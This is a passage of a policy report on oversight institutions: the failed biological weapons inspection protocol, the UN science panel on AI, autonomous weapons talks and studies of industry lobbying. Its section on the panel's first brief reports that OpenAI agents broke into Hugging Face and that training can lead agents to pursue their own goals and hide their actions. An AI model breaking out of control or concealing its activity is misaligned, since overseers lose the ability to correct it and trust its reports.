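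Politics may affect enforcement as much as the law does. In July, after the EU fined Google 890 million euros under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A fine for OpenAI or Anthropic could bring a similar threat. Several research and civil society groups had already urged the Commission's leaders to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

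## The rejected inspection system for biological weapons, 1995 to 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but gives nobody a right to inspect like the one the European Commission now has over AI models. From 1995, governments negotiated an additional treaty, called a protocol, that would have created an inspection system. The United States rejected it in July 2001.

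### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969 and supported a British proposal for a ban. The Soviet Union agreed in 1971 only on condition that the treaty contained no verification. It would not consider on-site checks until 1986, according to CISSM's *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (2019). Many governments also thought biological weapons had little military use, which probably made inspections seem less important.

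The convention forbids biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. It therefore allows growing anthrax to make vaccines but not weapons, so an inspector would have to judge the grower's intent. Oppenheimer and his colleagues had seen the same problem with uranium in 1946. A government that suspects another of breaking the convention can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

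The Soviet Union went on to employ tens of thousands of people on germ weapons. In 1979 anthrax broke out near a secret Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed tainted meat. President Yeltsin admitted the weapons work in 1992.

By then other governments wanted to add inspections. The United States blocked negotiations in 1991 because it thought no international system could verify compliance. The Clinton administration shared that doubt but believed more openness would deter some cheating (Ward 2004, *The BWC Protocol*). Talks began in Geneva in 1995.

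### What the protocol would have added

In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise draft of about 200 pages. Each government would have declared the sites that a weapons maker would find most useful, such as vaccine plants and some biodefence laboratories. A permanent international organisation would have visited some of these sites at random, and made "clarification visits" when a declaration left questions unanswered. A government that accused another of cheating could have asked a council of member states to approve a challenge investigation.

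*Allergic Reaction* (Rosenberg, 2001) describes how declarations and visits might have deterred a government without catching it. Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director, thought a cheating government would prefer to hide weapons work in a commercial plant, where orders for fermenters look normal. If it had to declare that plant, it would not risk a visit and would have to build a secret site instead, which is harder to supply and easier for spies to notice. This is plausible, but it works only for plants that must be declared, and Tóth's draft exempted most pharmaceutical plants.

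### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the other delegations that his government could not support the draft "even with changes". The official text, the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), gives three main reasons.

He argued that the system would not catch cheats. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and they kept changing. Governments would declare an almost random selection of these facilities, and inspectors would visit a random sample of that selection. Most visits would be to countries with large biotechnology industries, and those countries were the least likely to cheat.

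He also said that the system would endanger biodefence. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks, so it had the most to lose by describing its work. Finally, visits could expose companies' trade secrets. A plant's capacity shows how much its owner expects to sell, and the layout of its equipment may be what makes it efficient.

The government's main objections were well known before Mahley spoke, and Rosenberg had answered them in her article. She wrote that nobody had promised to catch every cheat. In September 2000 Mahley himself had told Congress that the aim was openness, which could "complicate the efforts of countries to cheat", and that he was confident of protecting confidential information. Rosenberg also blamed much of the draft's weakness on American negotiators, who had insisted on exemptions for biodefence sites, a ban on taking samples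 during ordinary visits and the host country's control over access. Her complaint is fair, though Mahley maintained that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced reliable information.

Mahley's objections were especially hard to satisfy together. Any change that made cheats easier to catch, such as letting inspectors go anywhere and take samples, would also expose more biodefence and trade secrets. The conflict was real, and Mahley openly called it a dilemma. A government that wanted an agreement could still have said how much exposure it would accept in return for how much openness. *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) reported from Geneva that Washington instead rejected any further effort to negotiate the protocol.

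### What the drug companies wanted

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), which represents large drug companies, had campaigned against visits to plants not accused of wrongdoing. Its main concerns included the loss of confidential information and unjustified damage to companies' reputations, according to a summary by the US Office of Justice Programs. In a joint letter quoted in *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol* (Brown, 2018), PhRMA and the trade groups for biotechnology and animal medicines called clarification visits "low-threshold challenge inspections" that would put research and business at risk.

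The companies' fear of theft was reasonable. A company may have invested heavily in one strain of bacteria, and a competitor that obtained a few living cells could grow as many more as it wanted.

But the companies accepted some inspection. Lisa Seachrist, writing for the trade publication BioWorld, reported that they favoured "extensive declaration" and challenge inspections. Members of PhRMA's committee on the convention also worked with arms control experts from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Their joint paper, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000), proposed that a plant's managers should decide what inspectors could see, and that companies should have a say in who the inspectors were. The two groups still disagreed about visits without an accusation.

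The American government therefore went further than the industry had asked. Rosenberg, who helped write the joint paper, thought that officials had encouraged the companies' complaints and used them as cover for their own worries. She had long supported the protocol, but the gap between the companies' demands and the government's decision fits her account. She noted that European drug companies, often branches of the same multinationals, had cooperated with governments that favoured the protocol. Lobbying made the rejection easier, but regulatory capture does not explain it well.

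### The secret biodefence projects

On 4 September, six weeks after Mahley's statement, The New York Times revealed three secret American projects in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001). The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without a fuse, because it feared someone was selling the design. Pentagon experts had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from parts anyone could buy, to see how easily terrorists could do the same. The CIA and the Pentagon used harmless substitutes for germs in these tests. The Pentagon also planned to recreate a modified anthrax strain Russian scientists had made, to find out whether it could defeat the vaccine given to American soldiers.

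Administration officials told the reporters that the need to keep such projects secret was "a significant reason" for rejecting the protocol. The laboratory in Ohio that was to make the anthrax would probably have been open to inspectors. When a journalist asked the Pentagon's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, whether secrecy had played any part, she answered, "Absolutely not." But her denial is hard to accept in full, because in the same reply she listed the exposure of biodefence capabilities among the government's concerns (International Information Programs, *Transcript*, 2001).

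There was a good argument for secrecy, since describing what a country is defending against can show an enemy where it is weak. But secrecy had also weakened control inside the government. Former officials said that even the White House had not known the full extent of the work. A State Department official had argued that building the model bomb broke the convention. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, called the research "foolish, but not illegal". *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) quotes a European official who feared that other countries would now find it easier to pass off suspicious work as defence.

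The projects also support Mahley's doubts about inspection. American officials who knew the details could not agree whether the model bomb was defensive, and foreign inspectors with less information would hardly have done better.

### Other governments' objections

Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, argues that the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted the protocol to define terms such as "biological weapon" and to set quantities of germs that a country could hold without suspicion. A Canadian delegate asked sarcastically whether the Soviet Union had broken the convention because it did not know what the words meant. Ward thought these definitions and quantities would give countries legal ways to hide a weapons programme.

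Russia at first wanted investigations to require authorisation from the Security Council, where it had inherited the Soviet veto. It later proposed excluding evidence from defectors. Russia and China opposed investigating suspicious outbreaks of disease, which would have ruled out an inquiry into an outbreak like the one at Sverdlovsk. Pakistan wanted the right to refuse an investigation on national security grounds.

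Iran, China, India and Pakistan also attacked the Australia Group, through which exporting countries coordinate limits on sales of equipment and materials that could help make chemical or biological weapons. The convention promises scientific exchange for peaceful purposes, and many developing countries thought these limits broke that promise. Ward suspected that Iran wanted the equipment for weapons. On 4 May 2001, a group that included China, Iran and Pakistan declared that "wide differences" remained and asked to return to the older text, which was full of unresolved alternatives. The talks worked by consensus, so any one of these governments could have blocked the protocol.

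Ward had a reason to spread the blame beyond Washington. Rosenberg pointed out that the most critical governments had objected to parts of Tóth's draft without rejecting it, and that American silence at the spring session let them hide behind Washington. Some may have been bargaining, since China and others had won late concessions in the chemical weapons talks and then accepted the result. Ward thought the dissatisfaction was much deeper this time. His evidence suggests that a quick agreement in 2001 was unlikely, but the American withdrawal left this untested.

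### How the chemical industry came to support inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which President George H.W. Bush signed in 1993, requires declarations and routine inspections. Chemical companies once had much the same worries about it as drug companies later had about the protocol. At a Senate hearing in April 1997, reproduced in FAS's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, Senator Jesse Helms quoted an industry leader who had said in 1989 that a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential".

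Fred Webber, the president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, answered that the industry had since helped to write the inspection rules and had tested them repeatedly. A plant facing routine inspections could negotiate in advance what inspectors would see. About 2,000 American sites would have to file declarations, mostly short forms, and only about 200 of them would also have inspection duties.

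Chemical companies also stood to lose money if the United States stayed out of the chemical treaty, because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that do not join. Webber estimated that $500 million to $600 million of imports and exports was at stake. The drug companies seem to have had no similar incentive to support the biological protocol. They did not oppose inspection in principle, since the Congressional Record shows that PhRMA also asked the Senate to approve the chemical treaty.

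On paper, the biological protocol protected secrets better than the chemical treaty did. It used the chemical treaty's rules for limiting inspectors' access and also banned sampling during ordinary visits. In a mock inspection for the chemical treaty, samples collected outside a rocket propellant building had revealed classified details of what was made inside.

Trials of biological inspections gave mixed results. During the talks, countries other than the United States, mostly its allies, reported 12 trial visits, and all concluded that visits would increase confidence and that companies could protect their secrets. The United States contributed no official trial reports, but Brown describes an American trial at a government-owned site. The visitors learned little that was commercially sensitive, but they found it "almost impossible" to show that nobody was doing weapons work there, and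 became more suspicious of the areas they could not enter. The American trial therefore supports the complaint that inspectors would miss cheats more than it supports the complaint about trade secrets.

The greatest difference is in the weapons themselves. Making chemical weapons on a large scale takes tonnes of ingredients that are often toxic and corrosive, so the plants are few and recognisable. Inspectors can compare what a plant bought, made and shipped. For some chemicals, the treaty's checks start only at 30 tonnes of production a year. Bacteria, by contrast, can double in 15 minutes, so a count of current stock is a poor guide to how much there will be the next day. Ward notes that equipment in a single room could produce the few kilograms needed for a devastating attack, and that a government could wait until it had decided to attack before growing them.

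### Whether opposition or biology defeated the protocol

American officials had known from the start that biology would prevent the protocol from ever working as well as the chemical treaty, and they had negotiated for six years with a more modest goal. That difficulty therefore does not explain why the United States left in 2001. What had changed by then was that a new administration had taken office and secret biodefence work had grown.

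The politics of the chemical treaty had also been different, because the industry that would have to admit the inspectors told senators in 1997 that it could live with them. No American industry did that for the biological protocol. Opponents of the chemical treaty had made much the same case, that nobody could verify it and that inspectors would steal secrets. They included Donald Rumsfeld and Dick Cheney, who by 2001 were defense secretary and vice president.

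Opposition inside the American government was therefore the immediate cause of the failure, and the opponents had a strong argument based on the biology. A weak inspection system can do harm if a cheat passes a visit and then uses the result as proof of innocence. But some American officials had favoured a smaller protocol, with limited declarations, strong challenge investigations and a modest organisation, and the drug companies took a similar position. Leonard told Congress that finishing even the imperfect draft would improve American security, according to the summary published with Mahley's testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). Russia and China might well have blocked the smaller version because they disliked strong investigations, but Washington could then have shown the world that they were the ones refusing inspection.

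### The working group in 2026

In November 2001 President Bush proposed that countries write the Biological Weapons Convention's bans into their criminal law, so that the bans applied to individuals as well as governments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Seeks Broader, Tougher Germ Treaty*. Verification returned to the formal agenda only in 2022, when the convention's members created a working group to strengthen the treaty, with a mandate that includes "possible legally-binding measures".

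CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by the end of the group's ninth session, in August 2026, delegates had agreed at least provisionally on 93.5 percent of its draft report. The draft would create two new mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for international cooperation. Delegates were still settling which verification subjects future discussions might cover, so adopting the report would not start any inspections.

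The tenth and last session under the group's mandate opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told delegates that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, and that AI and biotechnology were making biological weapons easier to develop. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he was optimistic about an agreement, but that the process "risks imploding" without one. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, doubted that many governments would pay for another four years of talks when they review the convention in 2027.

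## The United Nations science panel on AI and the exclusion of military uses

The United Nations created its science panel on AI through the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, whereas the biological weapons talks needed consensus. Governments nevertheless kept military AI out of the panel's mandate, and a single country can still block an agreement in the main talks on AI weapons.

### What the panel does

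The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals rather than as government representatives. World leaders agreed to create it in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and the UN General Assembly settled the details on 26 August 2025. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel publishes one report a year, plus shorter briefs when it sees a need. The reports summarise existing research and must be "non-prescriptive", so the panel can warn that a danger is growing but cannot tell governments which law to pass. It has no right to test companies' models or demand their documents.

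Each year the panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of up to two days that is open to companies and campaigners as well as governments.

The panel has no budget of its own. The secretary-general must support it "within existing resources", and the resolution invites donations, which must be public, from governments, foundations and companies. An AI company could therefore help to pay for the panel that assesses its products. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. When the Assembly reviews the Compact, at a session that starts in September 2027, it may also decide whether the panel should continue. By then the panel will probably have published only two annual reports.

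### How the mandate narrowed

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations in 2025. In February they collected governments' ideas in the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which proposed a wider role for the panel than the final resolution gave it. The panel would have looked ahead for new developments, offered "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies" and started some research of its own. The final resolution mentions neither early warnings nor new research. The elements paper did not exclude military AI.

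The panel's structure also changed. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes the March version, in which the secretary-general would have chosen 20 experts to lead the work and the Assembly would have elected 40 advisers to contribute to it. By May the draft proposed a single panel of 40, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. An independent committee would have appointed its members, and governments would have discussed its work twice a year in a new "Plenary on AI". The next draft dropped the committee and the plenary, and had the secretary-general propose a list of members for the Assembly to approve.

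The military exclusion widened over successive drafts. The second revision, the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), used "non-military" only to describe the Compact. In the third, negotiators applied the limit to the resolution itself. The fourth, dated 17 July, extended it to everything the panel and the Dialogue might do. The Assembly adopted that wording, under which the activities of both bodies are "limited to the non-military domain" and "do not refer to artificial intelligence ...".

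The drafts do not record which governments asked for this limit. Since the Compact had already left out military matters, the negotiators may have thought they were only making an existing limit explicit. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (June 2025), by GPD, a group that works on human rights and technology, warned that the limit could leave out many "dual-use" systems, which have both civilian and military uses.

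Governments also weakened the Dialogue's planned outcome. In the third draft, it was a General Assembly resolution on AI governance. It became a declaration in the fourth draft and only "common understandings" on priorities in the final text. But governments strengthened the panel's conflict-of-interest rules. The second draft encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts, while the final text requires them to.

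Much of the bargaining was about who would control the panel. A bloc of developing countries that negotiates together with China refused to support the June draft. According to GPD, the bloc wanted governments to lead and poorer countries to get more help. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc and wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, recalls that it wanted a light link between governments and the panel. He says richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence.

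### The American objections

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, so the United States did not formally oppose the panel at that stage. A month later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

António Guterres, the secretary-general, chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies had reviewed them. In February 2026 the Assembly approved his list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, while China, Russia and most of America's allies voted in favour. According to the Inquirer, Lauren Lovelace, an American diplomat, said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained about the "nontransparent way"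 Guterres had picked the members.

The panel has no authority over AI, so her first complaint is about what the panel might lead to. Her second complaint is stronger, because negotiators had dropped the independent appointment committee.

Governments' later attempts to influence the UN's work on AI make the worry about authoritarian states more reasonable. In late November 2026 Russia proposed a draft resolution on support for the panel and the Dialogue. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. A committee of the Assembly approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that Ireland, speaking for the EU, accused the sponsors of trying to influence the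 review of UN digital policy before it had properly begun. Mexico voted for the draft but asked other governments to respect the panel's existing mandate. Russia's draft also leaves out military AI.

### The panel's first reports

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The report found that the complexity of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but may get clear evidence only when it is too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

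The report came out the week before the first Dialogue was scheduled to meet in Geneva. Expectations for that meeting were low because, under the 2025 resolution, its only formal product is a summary by its two chairs. Harder bargaining should come at the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, whose chairs must try to get governments to agree on the "common understandings".

On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face that summer. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. It blamed neglected cybersecurity first, but was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they are doing. The brief was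 in effect an early warning, so the panel's narrower mandate had not stopped it from issuing one.

The brief also came close to the panel's exclusion of military uses by suggesting that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", the UN's term for countries' shared responsibility for keeping the peace. The panel could study this case because the agents belonged to a company. If similar agents had escaped from a defence ministry's test, any government could have cited the resolution to object to a brief about it.

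### How the climate panel deals with governments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, gives governments much more say over its conclusions. Its scientists assess published research in reports that can exceed a thousand pages, and governments approve a short summary of each report line by line. The scientists draft the summary and governments send comments. Delegates then meet the scientists for several days to go through the text. A sentence passes once no government objects to it. The scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the full report, which governments accept as a whole without editing.

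This procedure lets governments weaken the summary. In 2014 they deleted almost three-quarters of a draft section on international cooperation, according to the economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter it summarized. The chapter remained, but far fewer people read the chapters than the summary.

The same procedure makes it harder for governments to dismiss the text that remains. In 1995 Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a statement that people were changing the climate, and the meeting agreed on "discernible human influence". By 2021 governments had approved a sentence that called human influence on warming "unequivocal". An oil exporter that approved that sentence cannot easily dismiss it as the opinion of a few activists. But approval does not guarantee support. In December 2018 the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait stopped a climate conference from "welcoming"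 an IPCC report whose summary governments had approved two months earlier.

The AI panel has no such approval step. Its co-chairs hear governments' views in the General Assembly up to twice a year, but no delegate can delete a sentence from its reports. This is probably the better arrangement for AI, since an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years and the panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in within about two months. But it also means that a government can ignore the panel's findings without going back on anything it has approved.

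### The talks on autonomous weapons

The main talks on military AI concern autonomous weapons, one of the two uses of its AI that Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon. They take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 members. In 2016 they set up an expert group, which has worked on autonomous weapons since then.

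Most countries want new rules on autonomous weapons. In the General Assembly, 166 countries supported a resolution on these weapons in December 2024, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed it. The United States joined the opponents in 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records similar support in October 2026. But Assembly resolutions are not binding, and the Geneva convention can produce binding rules only if no member objects.

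When talks require consensus, a reluctant country can get weaker and weaker wording by continuing to refuse, even without allies or a better argument. The other countries keep offering it because they will have no agreement if the talks fail. The climate panel also needs consensus, but the scientists who write its reports can point to the evidence and refuse a change, a role that nobody has in the weapons talks.

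The convention's review conference in November 2026 went this way. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By the middle of the week 98 countries supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and a clear majority wanted to negotiate one by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes what happened to that proposal:

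- By Thursday evening all its main terms were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Some delegates wanted to "consider and formulate" rules instead of negotiating them.
- On Friday and into the night, a proposed "protocol", the convention's name for a binding addition, became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts.
- At about two on Saturday morning the text still promised to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases.
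- By half past three the text said "elaborate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

Members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the target date. Løvold, who wants a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States, though he says Russia was the last to hold out. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to both countries and reports that the agreement leaves open whether any future rules will be binding.

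China says it favours a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, but it has also tried to keep the scope narrow. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that in 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of these weapons. China has also proposed banning only weapons that meet several conditions, one of which is that nobody can switch them off once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would do little to restrict China.

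The military powers have a reasonable argument for caution. Each fears giving up a useful weapon while its enemies keep theirs, and cheating would be hard to detect. An inspector cannot easily tell whether a drone's software waits for a person's approval, and an update could remove that step overnight. Requiring consensus also gives these powers a reason to stay in the talks, because they can block a result they consider dangerous.

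Supporters of a treaty could leave Geneva and negotiate without the countries that refuse. Campaigners against landmines did this in the 1990s, and more than 160 countries joined the resulting ban. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 five members that border Russia decided to leave. A ban on autonomous weapons negotiated this way might still discourage their use, but it would probably not bind the countries most able to build them.

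### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands started a separate series of summits in 2023 that covered more than weapons and included companies. The United States and China endorsed a loose call to action at the first summit, in The Hague. The Japan Times (2024) reported that about 60 of the 96 countries at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, including the United States but not China, supported a "blueprint for action".

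Support fell at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Dawn reports that only 35 of 85 countries signed 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI weapons. Digital Pakistan names Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine among the signers. Neither the United States nor China signed. UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use* cites delegates who said tension between the United States and Europe had made other countries hesitate. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma", in which countries want responsible limits but do not want to be the only ones to observe them.

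The principles were voluntary, so no country needed a veto and the summit could publish them without the United States or China. Being voluntary made the principles easier to agree on but less useful. The United States also led its own voluntary declaration on military AI but has suspended that work, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*.

Many governments now want a single UN process for all military AI. They held informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. China and Russia attended, but the United States did not. China supported a new process. Russia said it could accept one that worked by consensus and included all the major powers. If the United States continues to stay away, Russia's condition would postpone the process indefinitely.

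### Whether the exclusion was worth it

The best argument for keeping military AI out of the science panel's mandate is that the major powers would otherwise have rejected the panel. Their later conduct makes this plausible. In 2025 the United States and Russia both voted against a resolution that mainly arranged the informal talks on military AI, so they would probably have objected to 40 independent scientists studying the same subject. The exclusion did not keep American support, since the United States voted against the panel's members. But Russia and China voted for them, and might not have if the panel could examine their armed forces.

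Defenders can also say that military AI has its own forums. None of these has an independent science panel, though the UN's disarmament research institute opened a centre on AI and security in June 2026. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* excludes civilian AI, just as the panel's resolution excludes military AI, so neither clearly assigns the task of tracking a model from civilian to military use.

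Armed forces increasingly use the same models as everyone else. The Pentagon's version of Claude, for example, was closely related to the one that businesses use. A model that sometimes ignores instructions may do so in military use as well as in business. The EU's exclusion of defence uses creates a similar problem.

The wording excludes "military purposes" and not every model that an army might buy, which limits the damage. The panel can study whether AI agents obey instructions in a company's tests, and a defence ministry can read its findings. But the panel cannot properly assess how often targeting software mistakes civilians for soldiers, or whether faster decisions make a crisis more likely to become a war. Independent scientists are badly needed on those subjects because governments keep most of the evidence secret.

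The Assembly could widen the mandate by a majority vote when it reviews the Compact. Supporters of the panel may decide not to ask for this, because reopening the text would also let governments that want more control over the panel try to rewrite it.

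## What systematic studies find about industry influence and the survival of agencies

Famous disputes, such as those over the UN panel, OpenAI's board and the Office of Technology Assessment, are a poor guide to how often opponents of oversight bodies succeed, because a body that nobody attacks gets little press. Some researchers have instead counted reports of corporate influence on AI policy, or tracked what happened to hundreds of agencies, rules and lobbying campaigns.

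### Reported influence on AI policy

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of corporate influence in 100 news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy (such as lobbying), conflicts of interest (such as officials taking industry jobs), market influence, evasion of the law, and influence on knowledge and public debate. Two people read each article separately, marked the mechanisms it described and then resolved their disagreements, which left 249 instances.

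The two most frequent categories were influence on knowledge and debate, such as hyping a technology or playing down its risks, and evasion of the law. In 17 percent of the articles, a company ignored existing laws, and in 14 percent it stretched their meaning. About half of the articles contained an argument that served to justify industry influence, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

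The results depended heavily on where the articles came from. Researchers had shared 25 articles in a private forum, in a collection on regulation and corporate influence. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France between October 2023 and March 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the shared articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories. Neither figure measures how common lobbying is, because reporters may ignore routine lobbying and researchers probably share the stories that worry them most.

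The mechanisms were also hard to identify. Before discussing the 100 articles, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 and had none in common in 35. One reader thought a partnership between Mistral and Helsing, a German defence start-up, was economic coercion of the German government. The other disagreed, and the team dropped the label. Such discussions correct mistakes, but another team might well have reached a different total.

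Many of the 249 instances that Birhane and colleagues list would not count as capture even if everyone agreed on how to label them. For example, a company that breaks copyright law to train a model has not necessarily influenced any regulator. They acknowledge that their results show no causal effect on regulation, yet they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their list is useful for deciding what to investigate, but the count cannot show that capture is an emergency.

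For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts who worked on AI policy in government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. Experts in 15 of the interviews said that companies influenced which problems officials discussed and how officials thought about those problems. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings, came up in 13 interviews, influence through academics in 10 and the selective release of information in 9.

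Most of these experts still did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about rules that keep out competitors, Stigler's original concern, which came up in only three interviews. They also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which shows how hard it is to agree on the public interest that capture is supposed to harm.

None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose models, and they saw a list of possible mechanisms before choosing the important ones, which may have influenced their answers. The study is also dated. No interviewee suggested that companies were trying to change who governs AI, a category that for Wei and colleagues includes weak federal rules that override state laws, but less than 18 months later the House of Representatives had passed a ban on enforcing most state AI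 laws.

An anonymous employee of a European think tank suggested that some companies might be deliberately slowing the committees that write AI standards. The EU later gave the lack of standards as a reason for delaying its high-risk rules, but one person's suspicion is weak evidence that companies caused the delay.

### What lobbying totals leave out

Lobbyists are easier to count than private conversations because they must file disclosure forms with Congress. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 people lobbied the US federal government on AI in 2025. They made up 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. Many lobbyists have several clients, so the report also counts pairings of a lobbyist with a client. Companies or business groups were the clients in 82 percent of the 6,110 pairings.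 The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, 91, followed by Microsoft with 63.

The count includes any lobbyist whose forms mentioned AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles at least once during the year. Someone who raised AI at one meeting therefore counts as much as someone who worked on nothing else. The search also missed some people, such as those who lobbied for data centres but wrote only "energy infrastructure" on the form.

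OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money, counted 774 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2025, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. Tanglis and O'Grady found more than 1,000, probably in part because they included data centres and autonomous vehicles. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026) puts spending on AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million.

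These totals show who lobbied but not what they wanted. Software and services companies accounted for less than a third of the corporate lobbying. Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association each had dozens of lobbyists working on AI, and a streaming service or a hospital may want quite different rules than an AI developer does.

Tanglis and O'Grady nevertheless write that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Lobbying may have contributed to the lack of federal regulation, but Congress also fails to pass laws on subjects that attract few lobbyists. In the middle of that record year, the Senate also rejected the ban on state AI laws, which would have freed AI companies from many rules.

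### Comments on proposed rules

Public comments offer better evidence of influence. Before a US federal agency issues a rule, it generally has to publish a draft, invite written comments and consider them, so researchers can compare what people asked for with what the agency did.

In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only comments from businesses influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as businesses submitted a larger share of the comments.

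*Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 rules that agencies had sent to the president's budget office for review, a stage at which the White House can still change them. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied during the review, but not when only public interest groups did. An agency that resists pressure during the public comment period may therefore face it again at the White House.

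Both studies are good evidence that business influences ordinary federal rules more than other groups do, but they do not show that the public lost as a result. For example, a factory owner may know that a proposed deadline is impossible, and an agency that extends it may have improved the rule.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the evidence offered in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. This does not fit the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, since their comments should then have been full of sources.

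Self-citation was common in every kind of organisation, but 38 commenters, the top 5 percent, made 55 percent of the self-citations. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information.

The comparison holds length constant, so it does not show who sent regulators the most material in total. Citations are also a poor measure of what a developer knows, because a company's greatest advantage is knowledge of its own unreleased models, and it has no published source to cite for that.

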